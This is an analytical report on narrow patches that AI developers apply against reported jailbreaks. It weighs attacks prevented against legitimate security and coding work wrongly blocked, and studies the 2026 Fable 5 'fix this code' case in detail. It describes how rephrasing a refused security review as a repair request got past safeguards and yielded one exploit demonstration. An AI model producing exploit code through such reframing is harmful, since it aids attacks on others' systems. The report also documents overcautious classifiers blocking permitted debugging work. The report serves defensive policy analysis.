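# Narrow Patches Against Specific Jailbreaks: What They Prevent and Who Pays for Them

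## What a narrow patch is and how it can block the wrong people

A narrow patch is a change to an AI model's safeguards that targets one reported technique for getting past them. The models are large language models, which write text and computer code in response to requests (prompts). Developers add safeguards to stop the models from helping with unwanted tasks, such as breaking into other people's computers, and patch the safeguards when users find ways around them. A patch blocks requests that used to go through, including some from attackers and some from people doing ordinary work. In computer security, both groups can send requests with exactly the same wording.

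### Jailbreaks, narrow and universal

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model that gets past its safeguards. A narrow jailbreak unlocks a specific behaviour and little else, while a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of blocked behaviour. *Constitutional Classifiers*, by Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), defines a universal jailbreak more strictly, as a prompting approach that reliably gets past the safeguards on the vast majority of queries in a domain and draws out detailed, specific harmful information.

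The researchers concentrate on universal jailbreaks because they are concerned about weapons, which take many steps to make. Their illustrative model gives a novice with full answers a 95% chance of getting each step right. If a jailbreak yields full detail only 60% of the time, and half the detail otherwise, the chance falls to about 77% per step. Over 50 steps, the novice with full answers succeeds about 8 times in 100, and the novice with less detailed answers about twice in a million. Real steps are not independent, as the researchers point out, and people recover from mistakes by asking again, so the model only roughly illustrates why breadth matters.

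Software attacks fit this picture less well. An attacker may need only one unknown flaw in a widely used program, and a narrow jailbreak could supply it. Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreak severity allows for this by letting raters raise the rating when a single output is severe enough by itself, even if the technique is narrow or unreliable. Other jailbreaks unlock almost nothing of value. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls a jailbreak minor if it reaches only requests that were very unlikely to be harmful and that the safeguards blocked as a precaution. A narrow jailbreak is therefore one that unlocks few things, however dangerous or harmless they are.

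### The layers of safeguards

Developers combine several imperfect safeguards, an approach called defence in depth. They train the model itself to decline dangerous requests. They also run safety classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests or answers they classify as dangerous. Access controls reserve the least restricted versions of a model for people or organisations the developer has vetted. Developers also monitor past traffic for misuse that shows up only across many requests, and Anthropic keeps 30 days of traffic on its most capable models partly for this purpose. OpenAI uses a similar set of safeguards. According to its *Safety overview* (2026) for its model GPT-6 Astra, it can also make the model refuse more readily for users it has flagged as potentially high risk.

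The classifier is a convenient place for a narrow patch because a developer can retrain it without changing the model it guards. Recent designs use two stages to reduce computation. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe a lightweight check that runs on every exchange and passes suspicious ones, about 5.5% of traffic, to a stronger classifier. The system then combines the two scores to decide whether to refuse, and it refuses about 0.05% of all traffic. The researchers write that no defence is perfectly robust and that adversaries typically develop new attacks against defences that used to work, so developers expect to keep patching.

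### How a developer makes a patch

Work on a narrow patch starts when an outside researcher, another company or a government reports a possible jailbreak. Anthropic takes reports of suspected cyber jailbreaks through HackerOne, a firm that runs reporting programmes for software companies.

The developer then tries to reproduce the bypass and find its cause. In a bounty programme that Sharma and colleagues ran, one apparent universal jailbreak turned out to come from a mistake in the software around the classifier. The classifier had correctly flagged the answer, but the software then let through up to 128 tokens (fragments of words), so retraining the classifier would not have fixed the problem.

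If the classifier did fail, the developer needs more training data than one reported example. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, had a language model write 1,000 imitations for each technique, spread over different harmful subjects, so that the classifier has a chance to learn the technique and not just the wording of one prompt. Sharma and colleagues found that when they trained on every attack that an automated system had counted as a success, their classifiers blocked too many harmless prompts. They instead kept only the attacks that had produced a real answer to the harmful question, and balanced them with a nearly equal number of harmless questions about the same dangerous subjects, such as whether international law bans chemical weapons.

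The choice of harmless training examples probably has a large effect on who gets blocked later. If few of them resemble a security engineer's work, training does little to keep the classifier from blocking that work.

The developer then retrains the classifier on a mixture of the reported examples, the imitations and the harmless requests. The retrained classifier gives each request a score, and the developer has to choose the threshold above which the system blocks a request. Peng and colleagues set theirs to keep the overall refusal rate the same as before the patch. Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations of thresholds and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks without exceeding fixed caps on false alarms. For example, on multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, their system's refusal rate could be at most half a percentage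 point higher than that of a model without classifiers.

Before release, the developer tests the patch on new examples of the reported technique, on altered versions not in the training data, and on harmless requests. OpenAI also runs regression tests, retrying the jailbreaks found in earlier rounds of testing. A trial on live traffic can follow. Cunningham and colleagues ran their system for a month in shadow mode, in which a classifier scores real requests without acting on them.

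All three research groups used WildChat to set thresholds or count wrongful refusals. WildChat is a reasonable stand-in for the general public's requests, but a security team's requests differ from those. A patch could therefore keep the refusal rate steady on general chat while blocking far more of what that team asks.

The same process can also make a classifier less strict. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes rewriting the rules on what to block, consulting experts, producing new training data, retraining the classifier and checking the result to let more harmless biology questions through.

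### Errors and the threshold

Suppose a model receives 10,000 requests in a day, 100 of them dangerous and 9,900 harmless, and the classifier scores each one between 0 and 1. The counts in the table are invented.

| Outcome | Meaning | Block above 0.8 | Block above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positive | Dangerous request, blocked | 80 | 95 |
| Miss (false negative) | Dangerous request, allowed | 20 | 5 |
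| False positive | Harmless request, blocked | 99 | 495 |
| True negative | Harmless request, allowed | 9,801 | 9,405 |
| False-positive rate | False positives as a share of all harmless requests | 1% | 5% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.5 keeps every existing block and adds every request that scored in between, so blocks of both dangerous and harmless requests can only increase. In this example, the developer blocks 15 more dangerous requests and 396 more harmless ones, or about 26 harmless requests for every dangerous one. The ratio is this high because harmless requests are much more common. At the lower threshold, 84% of blocked requests are harmless, even though the filter blocks only 5% of harmless requests.

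A developer who cares only about catching attacks ends up with a filter that few people could use. The prototype that Sharma and colleagues asked bounty hunters to attack refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. Better training methods brought the false-positive rate for the same set of rules down to about 1.74%. The new version also let through fewer of the recorded attacks, though nobody had yet attacked it directly. For a given classifier, moving the threshold reduces either missed attacks or false positives while increasing the other, but better training can reduce both. A patch made in a hurry may combine a threshold change with better training, and it is hard to tell from outside how much of each it involves.

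An overall false-positive rate can also hide a much higher rate for one group of users. If security staff send 400 of the 9,900 harmless requests and get 200 of the 495 false positives at the lower threshold, their false-positive rate is 50%. Everyone else's is about 3%, and the published figure would be 5%. A chemical-weapons filter built by Sharma and colleagues showed a similar pattern. It added 0.38 percentage points to refusals on a random sample of ordinary conversations, but it blocked an additional 3.4% of conversations about chemistry and wrongly blocked 26% of a set of very hard chemistry exam questions.

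### Why security work is the hard case

Sharma and colleagues found that larger classifiers generally made fewer mistakes on chemistry questions at the same level of protection, which gives chemists some hope. They attributed the errors mainly to the classifier's limited understanding of chemistry. Errors on security questions have an additional cause that a better understanding of the subject does not remove.

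Security skills are dual use, meaning useful for both defence and attack. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of the request "find vulnerabilities in my code". An engineer may send it to repair the code, and an intruder who has obtained somebody else's code may send it to break in. A defender who has found a flaw often writes a small program that triggers it, to prove that the flaw is real and see how bad it is. An attacker can take the same steps, but the defender then repairs the flaw and runs the program again to check that the attack now fails.

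In Anthropic's account, the legitimate case differs from the harmful one in who is doing the work and under what authorisation. The text a classifier reads may not include either fact, and a user who states them may be lying. If two requests and their context are identical, a classifier that sees only the text must give them the same score, so the system either blocks both the engineer and the intruder or lets both through. More training data does not help to distinguish them. Information from outside the conversation, such as a verified identity, might help, and access controls exist partly for this reason.

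Developers who rely on classifiers have to draw the line by type of task instead, as Anthropic does with four categories of cyber use that run from prohibited to benign. Anthropic moved the line for Claude Fable 5.1, a model released in September 2026. Its *System Card* (2026) states that all users may look for vulnerabilities in source code, although Anthropic had blocked part of that work on the earlier Fable 5. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* page lists penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system), vulnerability research and malware analysis as defensive work whose techniques can also do harm, and warns security professionals that the company's filters may catch them.

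A patch can also block programmers who have no interest in security. Debugging means finding out why code misbehaves, which is similar to looking for security flaws. When Anthropic patched Fable 5 in the summer of 2026, it acknowledged that the new classifier flagged more harmless coding and debugging requests.

### The safety margin and the fallback

Developers deliberately block some probably harmless requests, called a safety margin, to miss fewer dangerous ones. The margin also helps against jailbreaks because a technique that gets only slightly past the classifier unblocks requests that were unlikely to do harm anyway. A patch against such a technique therefore mostly restores the blocking of harmless requests.

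The margin also makes false positives harder to count. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 describes them as uses that the classifier is not intended to block. That wording excludes a penetration tester with a signed contract whose request falls in a category that the company blocks by design. A plainer definition, any harmless request that the classifier blocks, would include the tester. It is better for working out whom a patch harms, because the tester loses the same help whether or not the company intended the block.

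How much a blocked user loses depends on what happens next. Many systems no longer refuse outright but send the blocked request to a weaker model, called a fallback. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with its older model Claude Opus 4.8 as the fallback and called this a far better experience than a refusal. That seems right for everyday questions, but when only the stronger model could have found a flaw, the fallback may be little better than a refusal, and the user may not learn about the flaw. The loss can also extend beyond a single request. When OpenAI began rerouting suspicious traffic from GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for programming, to the older GPT-5.2, some of its checks applied to whole accounts. Affected users could regain access by joining a programme that verifies identity. OpenAI said it planned to move to checks on individual requests in most cases.

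How much harm a patch prevents and whom it wrongly blocks need separate evidence. A developer can measure how often the reported technique still works, but the harm prevented depends on what the technique gave attackers and whether they can get the same thing by another technique or from another model. Who gets wrongly blocked, and how badly it affects them, depends on whose work resembles the blocked technique, how often they need to do it, and what they can use instead. A patch that inconveniences hardly anyone might prevent nothing, and one that stops a serious attack might still take a tool away from the people who repair the flaws.

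## A documented case: the Fable 5 patch of July 2026

Anthropic's summer 2026 patch to Claude Fable 5 has an unusually full public record because the US government had forced the model offline over the jailbreak that the patch targets. Officials, Anthropic and an outside expert who had read the original report all described what the jailbreak did but disagreed about how serious it was. Anthropic then published a success rate for the patch and acknowledged that it would block harmless work more often.

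### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both products use the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of organisations in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for companies that use its models to defend software. According to Anthropic, the underlying model finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and better than all but the most skilled human experts. To make Fable 5 safe enough for public release, the company doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards in the month before launch and set a wider safety margin than for any earlier model.

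SC Media reported that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, got past these safeguards after a few hours with the launch version, using a jailbreak for single questions about finding and exploiting flaws. After about two days it had extended the jailbreak to tasks in which the model uses software tools over several steps, though it did not get the model to complete a long attack. These were interim results from a short test with methods the institute was still adapting, so the times are a poor measure of how robust the safeguards were. The results do show that experts had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards before Amazon reported one.

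Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, tested the model in the week of its release. Amazon's researchers found a way to get information from the model that could help in a cyberattack and promptly told Anthropic, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). On 11 June Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call about another subject, and they encouraged him to take it to Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary. Jassy told Bessent about the jailbreak, but also said he was concerned about the hacking abilities of every company's leading models. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning, according to *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026).

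On 12 June officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. Anthropic says the government called at 1 p.m., gave it 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and did not explain the threat. At 5:21 p.m. a letter arrived from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, requiring Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. US export rules treat access by a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the order covered Anthropic's own foreign staff as well as customers abroad. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, and by about 10 p.m. it had switched both models off for everyone. Nolan (2026) noted in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* that the government had never before used export controls to halt a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

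### "Fix this code"

Most of what outsiders know about Amazon's report comes from Katie Moussouris, who founded the security company Luta Security and co-wrote the international standards for disclosing software flaws. Anthropic gave her the report and asked for her opinion. On 15 June, she described the tests in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*.

The researchers used open-source programs with publicly catalogued flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. They gave this code to Fable 5, Mythos and Claude Opus, a less capable Anthropic model. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but complied when the researchers simply asked it to fix the code. The researchers then turned the output, in several manual steps, into scripts that test whether the repairs work.

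The two requests involve overlapping programming work. A model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, so an attacker could ask for repairs in order to locate flaws in somebody else's program, as Kahn (2026) pointed out in *'Fix this code'*. The test scripts are even closer to an attack, since a script that checks a repair usually tries to trigger the original flaw. Moussouris said in the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* (2026) that, with further work, such scripts could become proof-of-concept code, small programs that show a flaw is exploitable.

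It is less clear how much of that work the model did by itself. Amazon has not discussed its findings publicly, but several people familiar with its concerns told Axios that the concerns centred on Fable 5 writing proofs of concept (*Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*). Moussouris's post emphasises the manual steps. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, issued on the night of the shutdown, mentioned only "a small number of previously known, minor vulnerabilities". On 30 June the company acknowledged that in one case Fable 5 had also produced code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's first statement had therefore left out evidence for Amazon's reported concern, though that evidence was a single demonstration.

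The choice of test code also limits what anyone can conclude from the report. Moussouris said it discussed no new flaws in real programs. People fear a model of this class mainly because it might find flaws that nobody else has found, and a test on catalogued and planted flaws cannot show whether "fix this code" would have led the model to find such flaws. To settle the question, someone would have to try the same request on difficult code with no known flaws.

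### The government's reasons for acting

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, gave the administration's side on 13 June. He said a partner trusted by both Anthropic and the government had found a way past the guardrails that separate Fable 5 from the full hacking abilities of Mythos. According to Sacks, the administration asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and Amodei declined. Sacks said the government imposed the controls only after that refusal and wanted to lift them once Anthropic had patched the jailbreak. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), Sacks argued that a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon is serious, and that Anthropic had itself lobbied for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon.

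The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* makes a similar argument. Anthropic had decided that the model was too risky to release publicly without safeguards. If people can easily get past the safeguards, the public version carries some of the same risk, and governments intervene against risks of that size in other technologies.

This reasoning holds if the bypass unlocked much of what Mythos can do, rather than one borderline task, because Anthropic had then given hundreds of millions of people access to a model it considered too dangerous to publish. Officials had about a day after Jassy's call to judge which it was, and a mistake in Anthropic's favour could have been hard to reverse. They also disliked the company's attitude. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the shutdown would never have happened if Anthropic had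 moved to fix the problem or pause access instead of dismissing the finding as isolated.

Suspicions about China may have added to the urgency. Nolan cites a report by the news site Semafor that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used Amazon's jailbreak. If so, this would be the only known use of the technique by a real adversary. But Semafor could not establish the basis for the suspicion, and Anthropic said the White House had not raised Chinese access to Mythos in their conversations. Tom's Hardware, also citing Semafor, reports that the group was suspected of gaining access to Mythos, a different problem that a patch to Fable 5 would not solve.

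The government later denied that it had acted on Amazon's word alone. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When a member of Congress asked whether the bureau had done its own analysis, Kessler said that was the job of the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the government. He also confirmed that other departments had not conducted a review and said the rules did not require one (S&P Global, 2026). Outsiders cannot easily check the evaluation. According to the Center for AI Safety, officials had reportedly told CAISI in June to stop publishing its evaluations of AI models.

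It is also unclear why the order applied to only one company. An administration official told Axios that other models did not reach the level of Mythos and so did not pose the same threat. That is a reasonable basis for treating the underlying models differently, but a weaker one for treating this jailbreak as an emergency, unless the jailbreak gave people something they could not get from other models.

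### Objections from Anthropic and the security profession

Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow and said it essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The company said that other public models could find the same flaws without any bypass, and that security staff used them for this every day. It warned that if recalling a model over one narrow jailbreak became the general standard, it would stop every developer's new releases, because no developer can prevent such jailbreaks entirely. But the company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, through a transparent process set out in law.

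Moussouris went further and argued that the behaviour was not a bypass. She wrote that the request worked because it was defensive, and that defenders find flaws, fix them and test the fixes every day. She predicted that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" and that any attempt would only make the model worse for defence. She had seen a similar problem as one of the experts who helped renegotiate the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among several dozen countries on exports of arms and dual-use technology. In 2013 its members added controls on "intrusion software" in language so broad that it also covered people disclosing flaws and responding to attacks. Defenders won exemptions after years of negotiation.

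Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised an open letter to Lutnick and the National Cyber Director on Sunday 14 June. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) reported over 40 signatories by that evening. There were about 100 when Kahn wrote on 15 June, and nearly 150 a day later. The signatories said Mythos-class models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", and that Fable 5's protections were so aggressive that security people had joked about them on launch day. Defense One (2026) reported that their requests included that the government give developers time to fix a problem before taking action.

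The letter is good evidence of what experienced practitioners thought of the order, but weaker evidence about the jailbreak. Moussouris wrote that her colleagues had signed without reading Amazon's report. Many of them also work for companies that use or sell such tools. Some in the profession found the letter inconsistent. Davi Ottenheimer, who also opposed the export controls, accused some signatories of playing down abilities they had earlier presented as a threat, and Zack Korman, a founder of an AI security company, said the letter's statements contradicted each other, according to SC Media. Korman added that most defenders would have no access to Mythos either way, since Anthropic reserved it for Glasswing members.

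The two sides were partly arguing about different things. Sacks was concerned with what the underlying model could do for someone who got past the guardrails, and Moussouris with what the researchers had got out of it. In *Governing Jailbreak Incidents*, published on 26 June, the think tank CNAS still described the severity of the jailbreak as contested and blamed this on the lack of a standing process for reproducing a reported jailbreak and testing it against other models.

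### The return and the new classifier

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington the weekend after the shutdown, but by 16 June the talks had reached an impasse. According to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan cite, officials insisted on guardrails that nobody could bypass, which many experts consider impossible with current methods. On 26 June the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It withdrew all the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July after an absence of about two and a half weeks.

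The model returned with a new safety classifier, which Anthropic had trained while working closely with the government. The classifier targets the behaviour in Amazon's report and blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic said the model may still give some information in a very small fraction of cases, though not in enough detail to help an attacker. Blocked requests still fall back to Claude Opus 4.8, and the system notifies users when it blocks one.

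Anthropic said in the same announcement that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, and that it would keep refining the classifier. It gave a figure for the technique but none for the harmless requests. A rise from 1% to 1.1% of debugging requests and a rise from 1% to 10% would both fit its description, so readers can't weigh the benefit against the added false positives from the announcement alone. Benchmark results from after 1 July give a better idea of how large the increase was.

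The extra false positives are not surprising, given what Anthropic permits and what it blocks. A description of Fable 5's safeguards, which Anthropic published after the return, lists debugging, secure coding and the repair of simple or already identified flaws as benign uses that the classifiers are not intended to block. It also says that Anthropic blocks the automatic generation of exploits. Amazon's technique starts with a permitted request and ends with something close to a forbidden one. A classifier that stops the technique early will probably stop ordinary repairs too, and one that triggers only when exploit code appears risks letting most of the technique through. Anthropic has not said at which point the new classifier triggers.

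Moussouris's prediction was partly right. Anthropic acknowledged that the patch had a downside for people doing ordinary programming, which is the kind of damage she had expected. But it also found a way to block the technique nearly every time, at least in the form Amazon reported. She might reply that blocking one way of asking for repairs is not a meaningful fix while users can ask in other ways, and the 99% figure does not refute that objection.

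According to Anthropic, CAISI tested the safeguards from before and after the patch and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. This judgement is somewhat credible because CAISI belongs to the department that had imposed the controls. It is less useful for assessing the patch, because it also covers the old safeguards, including the classifier that Amazon's researchers had bypassed, and so doesn't show how much the patch added. CAISI's error rates were not published either, so readers have only Anthropic's summary.

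### What other models could do

On 30 June Anthropic published its own comparison with other models. Many less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5 had, it found, and it named three: its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Every model it tested could also reproduce the one exploit demonstration. Here it named eight:

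- from Anthropic, Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8
- from OpenAI, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5
- from Moonshot AI, Kimi K2.7

Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, and it did not say how many attempts each model needed or what instructions the models received. The result is still plausible because the flaws were catalogued or planted, and two weeks earlier the signatories of the open letter had named several of the same models as capable of similar code review. Anyone with access to the report and the models could repeat the test. But the comparison covers only the tasks in Amazon's report, so it is little guide to what the same request might have elicited from Fable 5 on harder code.

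If the comparison is right, blocking those tasks on Fable 5 denied attackers almost nothing. When the new classifier blocks a request, the request goes to Opus 4.8 instead, one of the models that could find the same flaws and write the same demonstration. Opus 4.8 has its own safeguards and may refuse, but Anthropic had said on 12 June that other public models found these flaws without a bypass.

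Defenders also lose less, at least on simple flaws, because the weaker model can handle those as well. A programmer loses more when the classifier mistakenly flags a difficult but harmless debugging request, because the programmer wanted Fable 5 for its greater ability and gets Opus 4.8 instead. So the patch may do the most damage to work that has little to do with the jailbreak.

A defender of the patch could answer that it may have prevented uses nobody tested. If "fix this code" would also have made Fable 5 reveal flaws that only a Mythos-class model can find, blocking it early was sensible even though the demonstrated uses were trivial. Anthropic maintained that the technique had exposed no such abilities and had reached only into the safety margin. By that account, the patch restored a precaution rather than blocking a dangerous ability.

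### Attacks prevented and the price of access

The 99% block rate comes from the developer's own tests and measures the share of attempts with a known technique that were blocked. Estimating how many attacks the patch prevented would also require knowing how many attackers were using the technique or would have started to, how often it would have helped them break into something, and what they did once it stopped working. None of this is public. Apart from the unexplained suspicion about a Chinese-linked group, public accounts give no sign that anyone attacked a real system this way.

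The rate is also per attempt, not per attacker. If each attempt independently had a 1% chance of getting through, a person who made 100 attempts would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and Anthropic says that what gets through lacks useful detail, but persistence can make a high block rate less protective than it sounds.

The figure also doesn't cover displacement. An attacker who could no longer use the technique on Fable 5 might phrase the request differently, look for a jailbreak like the UK institute's, or use one of the other models Anthropic named. Danny Jenkins, who runs the security company ThreatLocker, told Herrera and Nolan that in a demonstration that week he had used a less capable Claude model to take over a machine completely with ransomware. This was one vendor's demonstration, but it suggests attackers had alternatives.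 Anthropic also couldn't monitor an attacker who moved to another company's model.

Anthropic had a separate reason to make the patch. Sacks had said that the government would lift the controls once the company patched the jailbreak. When Lutnick withdrew them, he referred to the risks "now presented" by the two models, in a post quoted by Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. A company that considered the jailbreak minor would still have patched it to get its main product back, so the patch is poor evidence that the technique was dangerous. It is also unclear how much the patch contributed to the settlement, because Anthropic made other promises at the same time, including staff and computing power for joint research and earlier government access to its most capable models.

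Users were better off with the patch than with the shutdown, because it restored access to Fable 5 for everyone, including hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain that had been using it, according to a member of parliament quoted by Nolan. But the patch took away some of the help that programmers had from the version released on 9 June, and it may have stopped few attackers or none. Without the export controls, Anthropic could have accepted a lower block rate in return for fewer false positives, or chosen not to patch against the technique.

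## What a simple model of attackers and users predicts

To choose among those options, a developer would have to compare the attacks that a patch prevents with the harmless work that it blocks. A simple formula for the net benefit is:

A·r·(1−d)·H − Σ N_g·Δf_g·c_g

The first part is the harm prevented. A is the number of attempts that use the reported technique over some period, and r is the share of them that the patch blocks. Of the blocked attackers, a share d succeed by another route, and the remaining 1−d give up or fail. H is the harm from each success.

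The second part is the loss to legitimate users, summed over every group g, such as security staff, other programmers and students. For each group, N_g is the number of harmless requests, Δf_g is the rise in the false-positive rate that the patch causes, and c_g is the average loss from one false block.

Many attempts that get past the safeguards never lead to a break-in, so H has to be an average that includes them. A should leave out attempts that the old safeguards would have stopped.

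Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) give a more detailed version of the first part in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*. They multiply the expected number of attempts, the damage per success and the chance of success, which rises with the time an attacker spends. Safeguards increase the time an attacker needs, and some attackers give up before then. The researchers then subtract the harm people would have done without an AI assistant, which has much the same effect as d. Their model has no term for harmless users, so it can estimate how much misuse safeguards prevent but not whether the safeguards are worth having.

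### A worked example

Suppose a coding assistant handles a million sessions in a month, each with one request, and 100 of them are attacks that use the reported technique. All the figures in this example are invented. The patch blocks 99% of the attacks and raises the false-positive rate on the other 999,900 sessions by half a percentage point. It stops 99 attacks and blocks about 5,000 harmless sessions, or roughly 50 for each attack it stops.

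This calculation assumes that every blocked attacker gives up. If 80% of them succeed some other way, the patch prevents only 19.8 attacks and blocks about 250 harmless sessions for each one. The number of people wrongly blocked is the same in both cases.

To compare the harm the patch prevents with the time users lose, we can measure both in dollars. If a false block costs a user $10 in lost time on average, the patch costs users about $50,000 a month. The last column shows how much harm each attack would have to do for the patch to break even.

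| Share of blocked attackers who succeed another way (d) | Attacks prevented | Harmless sessions blocked per attack prevented | Break-even harm per attack (H) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 | about 50 | $505 |
| 0.8 | 19.8 | about 250 | $2,525 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | about 5,050 | $50,500 |

If 80% of blocked attackers find another way (d = 0.8) and each attack does $1,000 of harm, the patch prevents about $20,000 of harm and costs users $50,000. At $10,000 per attack, it prevents $198,000, so it is clearly worth having. At $1 million per attack, it would be worth having even if 99% of blocked attackers found another way.

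Anthropic reasoned this way about biology when it launched Fable 5. It expected to block many legitimate biologists and chose to do so because it believed misuse in that field "could potentially be catastrophic". The argument is sound if the blocked requests could lead to the catastrophe. It is weaker for a narrow patch, because H is the harm people can do with the patched technique, not the worst harm possible with the model. If every blocked attacker succeeds elsewhere, the benefit is zero however large H is.

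Besides wasting an engineer's time, a false block can stop them from finding and repairing a flaw that somebody may later exploit. In the example, the patch would prevent no attacks on balance if one in every 250 wrongly blocked sessions would have prevented an attack of the same size. That rate seems far too high for most coding sessions, but it might not be for a team that looks for flaws in widely used software.

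### Why most blocked requests are harmless

In the example, only 99 of about 5,100 newly blocked sessions are attacks, or less than 2%, even though the patch catches nearly every attack and blocks only one harmless session in 200. This happens because the base rate, the share of attacks in all traffic, is only one in 10,000. The same effect explains why most blocked requests were harmless in the earlier example with 10,000 requests, where the base rate was one in 100.

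The effect has been familiar in computer security since 1999, when Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* applied it to systems that raise an alarm when they detect a break-in. Axelsson assumed a small office whose computers log a million events a day, 20 of them part of an intrusion. If a detector caught all 20 and raised a false alarm on one in 100,000 of the other events, about 66% of its alarms would be real. With false alarms on one in 1,000, only about 2% would be. Missing attacks made much less difference. At the lower false-alarm rate, a detector that caught only 70% of the intrusion events would still have 58% of its alarms be real. Axelsson concluded that false alarms, rather than missed attacks, limit how useful such a system can be.

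His security officer would soon learn to ignore the alarms. When a classifier blocks requests automatically, no officer reviews the alarms, and each false one blocks a user's legitimate request. A developer may therefore tolerate a higher rate of false alarms than it would if its own staff had to deal with them.

Recent detectors have the same problem. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) tests systems that detect when an attacker has taken control of an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks with software tools. One detector scored 0.879 on a standard measure of how well it ranks attacks above harmless activity, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. But with attacks at 2% of activity and the threshold set to catch 80% of them, it raised about 12 false alerts for every true one. If attacks made up 0.1% of activity, only about one alert in 250 would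 be real.

The false-positive rate also depended on the mix of harmless activity. The same detector flagged about 12% of ordinary harmless activity but 39% of harmless activity that resembled an attack. These were not jailbreak filters, so the rates do not carry over, but security professionals are in a similar position because much of their work resembles an attack. A low enough false-positive rate can overcome the base-rate effect. At the 2% attack rate, more than half the alerts from one of the tested detectors were still correct.

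Reducing a patch's false positives usually does more good than catching the last few attacks. In the example, raising r from 99% to 100% stops one more attack, before accounting for displacement, while halving the added false-positive rate spares about 2,500 harmless sessions.

### What determines where blocked attackers go

A blocked attacker can rephrase the prompt, switch to another company's model, or use an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without the developer's filters. If any of these is good enough for the task, d will be high, so d depends on the task as well as the patch. Anthropic found that several other models could do the tasks in Amazon's report, so d could be close to 1 for those tasks. It might be much lower for a flaw that only a Mythos-class model can find.

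How much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's abilities also changes over time. Anthropic's draft severity scale gives the example of Log4Shell, a serious flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw then would have rated as severe, assuming no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would rate zero today for what it adds, because every scanner detects the flaw. A patch can similarly lose its value as other models gain the same abilities, but users still face its false positives unless the developer removes it.

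A substitute can be equally capable and still be worse for the attacker. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) points out that a company may run its model on much faster hardware than an attacker has, or connect it to better tools. In one case it describes, jailbreaking the company's service gives the attacker about a hundred times as much effective computing per hour. That speed would matter to an attacker who has to scan thousands of programs before their owners repair them, but not to one who needs a single script.

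Criminologists study the same problem when police or property owners make a crime harder to commit. Bowers et al. describe the rational-choice view, in which offenders weigh the expected effort, risk and reward. Offenders are less likely to switch to alternatives if the effort or risk outweighs the reward. The measure may even deter people who hear of it from crimes it does not cover. The formula leaves out this possible benefit. It also treats an attack by another route as equally harmful, though an attacker who has to use a weaker model may do less damage. *The unintended consequences of crime prevention measures*, from CREST, a British research centre on security threats, argues that displacement does not mean a measure has failed and that people should compare the harm it prevents with the harm it produces.

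An attacker's skill probably matters as much as the available substitutes. A novice who can only copy a prompt may be stuck once developers patch it, while someone who understands why it worked can adapt it. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested four leading models against techniques they had mostly adapted from public sources. They expected exact copies of public prompts to work less well because developers patch the ones that circulate widely. Expertise made a large difference on the two weaker models. On xAI's Grok 4.5, 63 of 1,000 randomly assembled techniques were universal jailbreaks, compared with 385 of 500 assembled by experts.

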